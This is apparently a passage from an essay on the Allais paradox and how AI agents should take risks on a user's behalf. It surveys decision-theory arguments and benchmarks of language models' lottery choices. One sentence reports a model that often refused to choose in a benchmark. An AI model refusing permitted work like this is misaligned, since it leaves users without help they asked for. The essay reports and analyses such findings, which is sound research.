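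The philosophical dispute over the Allais pattern is partly a dispute about how to divide choices into values and biases. Each of these descriptions fits someone who chooses A and D:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Money | She gives certainty too much weight. |
| Money, and not losing after turning down a sure sum | She maximises expected utility. |
| Money, and a good guaranteed minimum | She follows Buchak's theory without error. |
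| Having as little money as possible | She gives certainty too much weight and picks the option she likes least. |

Further choices could test the second description, which implies that she would prefer C to D if the same chances came in stages. But no choice between lotteries over gains can distinguish the first description from the third, because both can use the same rank-dependent formula with the same functions. They differ only on whether the weighting is a mistake.

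People often agree about when someone is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann suggest building on that agreement. This may work for the last description, which hardly anyone would accept. It is less promising for the others because people disagree about the Allais pattern even after hearing the arguments. A system could learn to predict all of a person's choices between gambles without having any basis for deciding whether her preference for certainty is an error to correct or something she wants it to respect.

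## How should an AI system take risks on a person's behalf?

Suppose a system has solved the problem of inferring values. It knows how much a person values each sum of money and how she chooses between gambles, and she asks it to choose for her. If she would take A and D herself, the system can't both follow her choices and maximise her expected utility. It could adopt one of three policies:

- copy her choices as she makes them
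- copy the choices she would make after reflecting on them
- use only her utilities, and maximise their expected value

The table shows what each policy does for someone who fits Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates. To her, $3,000 is worth about 78% as much as $4,000.

| Policy | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Copy her choices | A | D |
| Copy her revised choices | A or B, depending on what she revises | C or D, depending on what she revises |
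| Maximise her expected utility | B | D |

The third policy would choose A and C for someone with square root utility.

### What each policy costs

An AI system that copies a person's choices leaves decisions about risk to the one who has to live with the results. The system also doesn't need a theory of rationality, because it doesn't have to judge whether her preference for certainty is rational.

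Copying her preferences causes trouble in tasks with several steps. For example, an assistant might apply for a grant on her behalf. The application has a 25% chance of passing the first round. If it passes, the assistant can accept a standard award of $3,000 or compete for $4,000 with an 80% chance of success. Before the first round, the overall chances are 25% for $3,000 and 20% for $4,000, as in C and D. She prefers D, so the assistant plans to compete and spends $50 preparing. Once the application passes, the choice is between A and B. She prefers A, so the assistant takes the standard award and wastes the $50. She loses money through the same weakness that makes such preferences exploitable, even though no one is trying to exploit her.

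A designer could make the assistant stick to its first plan, and it would then turn down a sure $3,000 just when its user would want it. The assistant could instead copy how the user chooses when the gamble is described in stages, since most people then play safe from the start. But almost any task can be described as one gamble or as a series of steps, so the designer would have to pick the description, and that would determine the assistant's choice.

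Copying her revised choices still gives her the final word, and it removes slips she would want to correct. But her answer may depend on how the system prompts her to reflect. In the Osnabrück experiment, arguments for and against the Allais pattern each changed the minds of more than a third of the people they were aimed at. An assistant that picks the argument therefore has some control over the answer. Showing her both arguments would be fairer, but she might still follow whichever she read last. Reflection also takes time, which is a problem for an assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions a day.

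Maximising her expected utility avoids both problems. The system can plan through any number of steps without reversing itself, and if certainty matters to her only as a way of getting money, the system gets her more of what she values on average. But the gain here is small. Using her utilities alone, the system calculates that B is worth a sure $3,104 to her, which is $104 more than A. Her own choices imply that B is worth only a sure $2,270, so by that measure the system has left her $730 worse off. It has also exposed her to a 20% chance of getting nothing, which she would have refused.

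The third policy also depends on what utility means. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes two interpretations. On the first, which many economists adopt, utility only summarises preferences that satisfy the axioms, so someone who chooses A and D has no utility function over money for the system to maximise. On the second, utility measures how much a person values each outcome, apart from any gamble. The system can then maximise expected utility, but this rules out what Thoma calls pure risk aversion, which is caution beyond what the diminishing value of money explains. Thoma argues that AI designers usually adopt the second interpretation without noticing that it commits them to a view about risk.

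### A representative or a tool?

AI agents carry out complex tasks with little supervision. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three linked papers, describes two kinds. A proxy agent represents its user, so it should copy her attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results, so its developers can set its attitude to risk or limit the range of attitudes the user can choose from.

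Whether an AI system should be a tool or a proxy depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious woman's financial adviser secretly stakes her retirement savings on a very risky bet, and the bet pays off. If she dislikes risk only because it threatens her savings, she has lost nothing she values. If she also cares about not having her savings put at risk, the adviser has harmed her even though she is richer. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the first view of risk fits tools and the second fits proxies.

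An AI system that follows a person's attitudes to risk may still have to choose between them when they conflict. For example, someone may want every investment to be safe and also want to be sure of a comfortable retirement. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a broker's illustration of how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio would have reached $389,519, with a maximum loss of 14% along the way, while an aggressive one would have reached $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A system that copied the person's caution in each investment might leave them with less than half as much money to retire on.

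Developers could compromise between full deference to the user and a single fixed setting. They could copy the user's attitude to risk but refuse reckless extremes, start from a default that she can partly adjust, or offer a menu of agents with different attitudes. They could also vary the setting by task, so that an agent takes more risks with restaurant bookings than with savings. But labelling the agents "conservative" and "aggressive" would not settle what to do about the Allais pattern, because a conservative agent might have a sharply curved utility function and choose A and C, or give extra weight to certainty and choose A and D.

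Another compromise is to predict a person's attitude to risk from her demographic group. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and asked the models to predict those people's choices between lotteries. The samples ranged from 64 people in Sydney to 997 in Hong Kong. Both models predicted more caution than people showed, although o1-mini came closer. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, prompts in Chinese gave worse predictions than prompts in English. These are old models, but the result shows how a system designed to defer to a person could misrepresent her.

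Buchak has proposed using the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk when a person's own attitude is unknown. Thoma finds this attractive for agents that act for individuals. It disadvantages people who would happily have taken B.

An agent may also take the wrong risks because it doesn't bear losses the same way its user does. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents that stop earning rewards when their budget runs out. If an agent has $100 left and nothing that happens after it runs out affects its score, it will treat losing $1,000 of its user's money as no worse than losing $100. Similarly, an assistant may treat a dissatisfied user's departure as the worst possible result, even though a very bad answer could harm her long after she leaves. Giving the agent the right utility function for money would not fix this, because its score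 leaves out some of the user's losses.

### One choice or a hundred?

The case for caution weakens when a system makes the same choice many times. In a single choice, A pays $3,000 for certain, while B has an 80% chance of paying $4,000 and a 20% chance of paying nothing. Over 100 independent choices, A pays $300,000 in total and B pays $320,000 on average. B pays less than A only if it wins fewer than 75 times, which happens about 9% of the time, and it pays less than $280,000 only about 0.6% of the time. Over 1,000 choices, the chance that B pays less than A is below one in 10,000.

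Thoma (2021), in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf?*, makes the same argument about lives. An automated rescue centre can send its team to one accident and save one person for certain, or to another and have an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Thoma thinks a reasonable person could choose the first. But a designer who must set a rule for 100 independent cases would save 100 people by always choosing the first, and can expect to save 150 by always choosing the second. Thoma puts the chance that the riskier rule saves fewer people at under 0.5%, and it is actually about 0.04%. Insisting on the safe option across that many cases seems unreasonable.

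The number of cases needed depends on how much better the riskier option is. Thoma also considers a variant in which the second accident offers only a 34% chance of saving three people, so the expected number of lives saved is 1.02, barely more than one. Over 100 cases, the riskier rule would still save fewer people about 46% of the time. It would take roughly 14,000 cases to bring that chance down to 5%.

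It also matters who receives the total. If one person makes all 100 choices and keeps the winnings, she has a good reason to let the system choose B. If 100 people make one choice each, each person still faces the gamble she would have refused, and about 20 of them will get nothing. If they agreed to share the winnings equally, each would get about $3,200 with little risk, and even cautious people might prefer B. Without such an agreement, the group can expect a larger total, but no member's own risk is reduced. Thoma accepts that when a designer imposes the riskier rule, a cautious user has no new reason to endorse it, because her own outcomes and probabilities stay the same.

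The rescue case supports the riskier rule more strongly, because the safe option doesn't guarantee in advance that any particular person will survive. Suppose someone knows that she will be one of the four people the team could save, but not which one. If the team always goes to the first accident, she has a 25% chance of rescue. If it always goes to the second, she has a 37.5% chance. Since she either survives or doesn't, even a very cautious person should prefer the second rule.

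The argument from scale fails when people share a risk. If a single event, such as a market crash, decides whether every B pays, then 100 choices have the same 20% chance of paying nothing as one choice. Partly shared risks are also a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crash that wipes out every B, and without a crash each B fails independently about 11% of the time, so each B still has a 20% chance of failing. Over 100 choices, B pays less than A about 10% of the time, close to the figure for independent risks. But when B pays less, it almost always pays nothing, and the 10% chance of this remains even over a million choices. Systems that serve many people can easily create shared risks, because copies of the same software may make the same mistake or buy the same asset at the same time.

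A system serving many people should therefore be less cautious only if the risks are largely independent and the people affected either share the gains or would each benefit from the riskier rule.

Thoma doesn't think either perspective is right for every system. In another example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would cause 300 deaths on average and changing lanes would cause 200. Many drivers might still stay in lane to rule out killing two people. If designers make cars choose as those drivers would, more people will almost certainly die. If they don't, owners will face the consequences of choices they would not have made. Thoma argues that this makes it hard to hold designers and owners jointly responsible, because one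 may reject a choice that the other can justify.

### How do language models choose between lotteries?

Companies increasingly build assistants on language models, whose own tendencies affect any choice the user's instructions leave open. Whether the model reasons before it answers is one of the biggest influences on these choices. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models choose almost completely rationally when they write out their reasoning, but that their choices are otherwise noisy and sometimes don't take probabilities into account at all.

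Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, including independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. The researchers then studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When it reasoned, its decision weights nearly matched the stated probabilities and its utility for money was nearly linear. A system like that would choose B and D. But Qwen3-4B's behaviour was easy to disturb, and it almost never gambled when the prompt told it to feel afraid.

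*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose differently for other people. Nine models chose between a sure number of game tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The table shows the sure amount at which each model stopped choosing the gamble. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that gambles when offered 9 tokens but accepts 10 gets a figure of 9.5, which counts as risk neutral. Lower figures mean more caution.

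| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
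| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |

Five of the nine models reliably chose differently depending on who would receive the tokens, and all five were most cautious when the recipients were humans. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, chose by expected value, or close to it, for every recipient. If a person relied on one of these four without mentioning her attitude to risk, it would in effect follow the third policy, with utility equal to money.

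These habits don't carry over reliably from small sums to large ones. In another test, the gamble gave an even chance of half or one and a half times its expected value. With an expected value of $10, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted a sure sum about 10% lower. With an expected value of $10 million, it accepted about 24% less, which means taking about $7.6 million instead of a gamble that paid $5 million or $15 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero to about 8%. Someone who had tried out an assistant with small sums could be surprised by how it handled their pension.

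Newer OpenAI models have moved towards risk neutrality. The switching point in the token gamble was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly just calculate the expected value, which would also explain why rewording the question rarely changes their answers. But Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were presented together or one at a time. The still newer Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

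These gambles can't reveal the Allais pattern, because the researchers used only even chances and didn't pair each choice with a scaled-down version.

An AI system can also seem as cautious as people in one problem while choosing in a very different way. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the coin game that Nicolas Bernoulli described, with a first prize of $2. The median bid was $10 or $20, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the answers, and either amount looks human. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes it worse for the player but gives it a finite expected value of $21. At the randomness setting that had produced the $10 median, 26 of the 28 models followed the expected value, so most were willing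 to pay more for the worse game. When asked to answer as a human would, models often bid less, but most of these patterns remained.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they tested were risk averse, to different degrees, when choosing between investment portfolios. The models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first, which may be why they looked more cautious than the models that calculated expected values. They almost always ranked portfolios consistently and rejected any that were plainly worse. But adding a clearly inferior third portfolio often changed how strongly they favoured one of the original two. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment.

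Despite the similar names, the independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns which options are on the menu, while the independence axiom concerns mixing lotteries together. A system that becomes more likely to choose B over A when someone adds a 70% chance of $4,000 to the menu violates the first condition, even if it never shows the Allais pattern. A system that always chooses A and D, whatever else is on offer, violates the independence axiom but not the first condition. Buchanan and Foster's result is therefore not evidence that language models reproduce the Allais paradox.

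Buchanan and Foster also showed that developers can change a model's attitude to risk by fine-tuning it, or training it further towards a chosen goal. The retrained model's choices closely matched the levels of risk aversion they had set. However, they described attitudes to risk using only a portfolio's expected return and the spread of its returns, and a rule like that can't reproduce everyone's choices. If a system scores each lottery by its expected payoff in dollars minus k times the variance, it chooses A over B only when k is above about 0.000078, and D over C only when k is below about 0.000057, so no value of k produces both A and D. Values between those two figures produce B and C, so a developer who tried to make the system suitably cautious could give it the reverse pattern instead.
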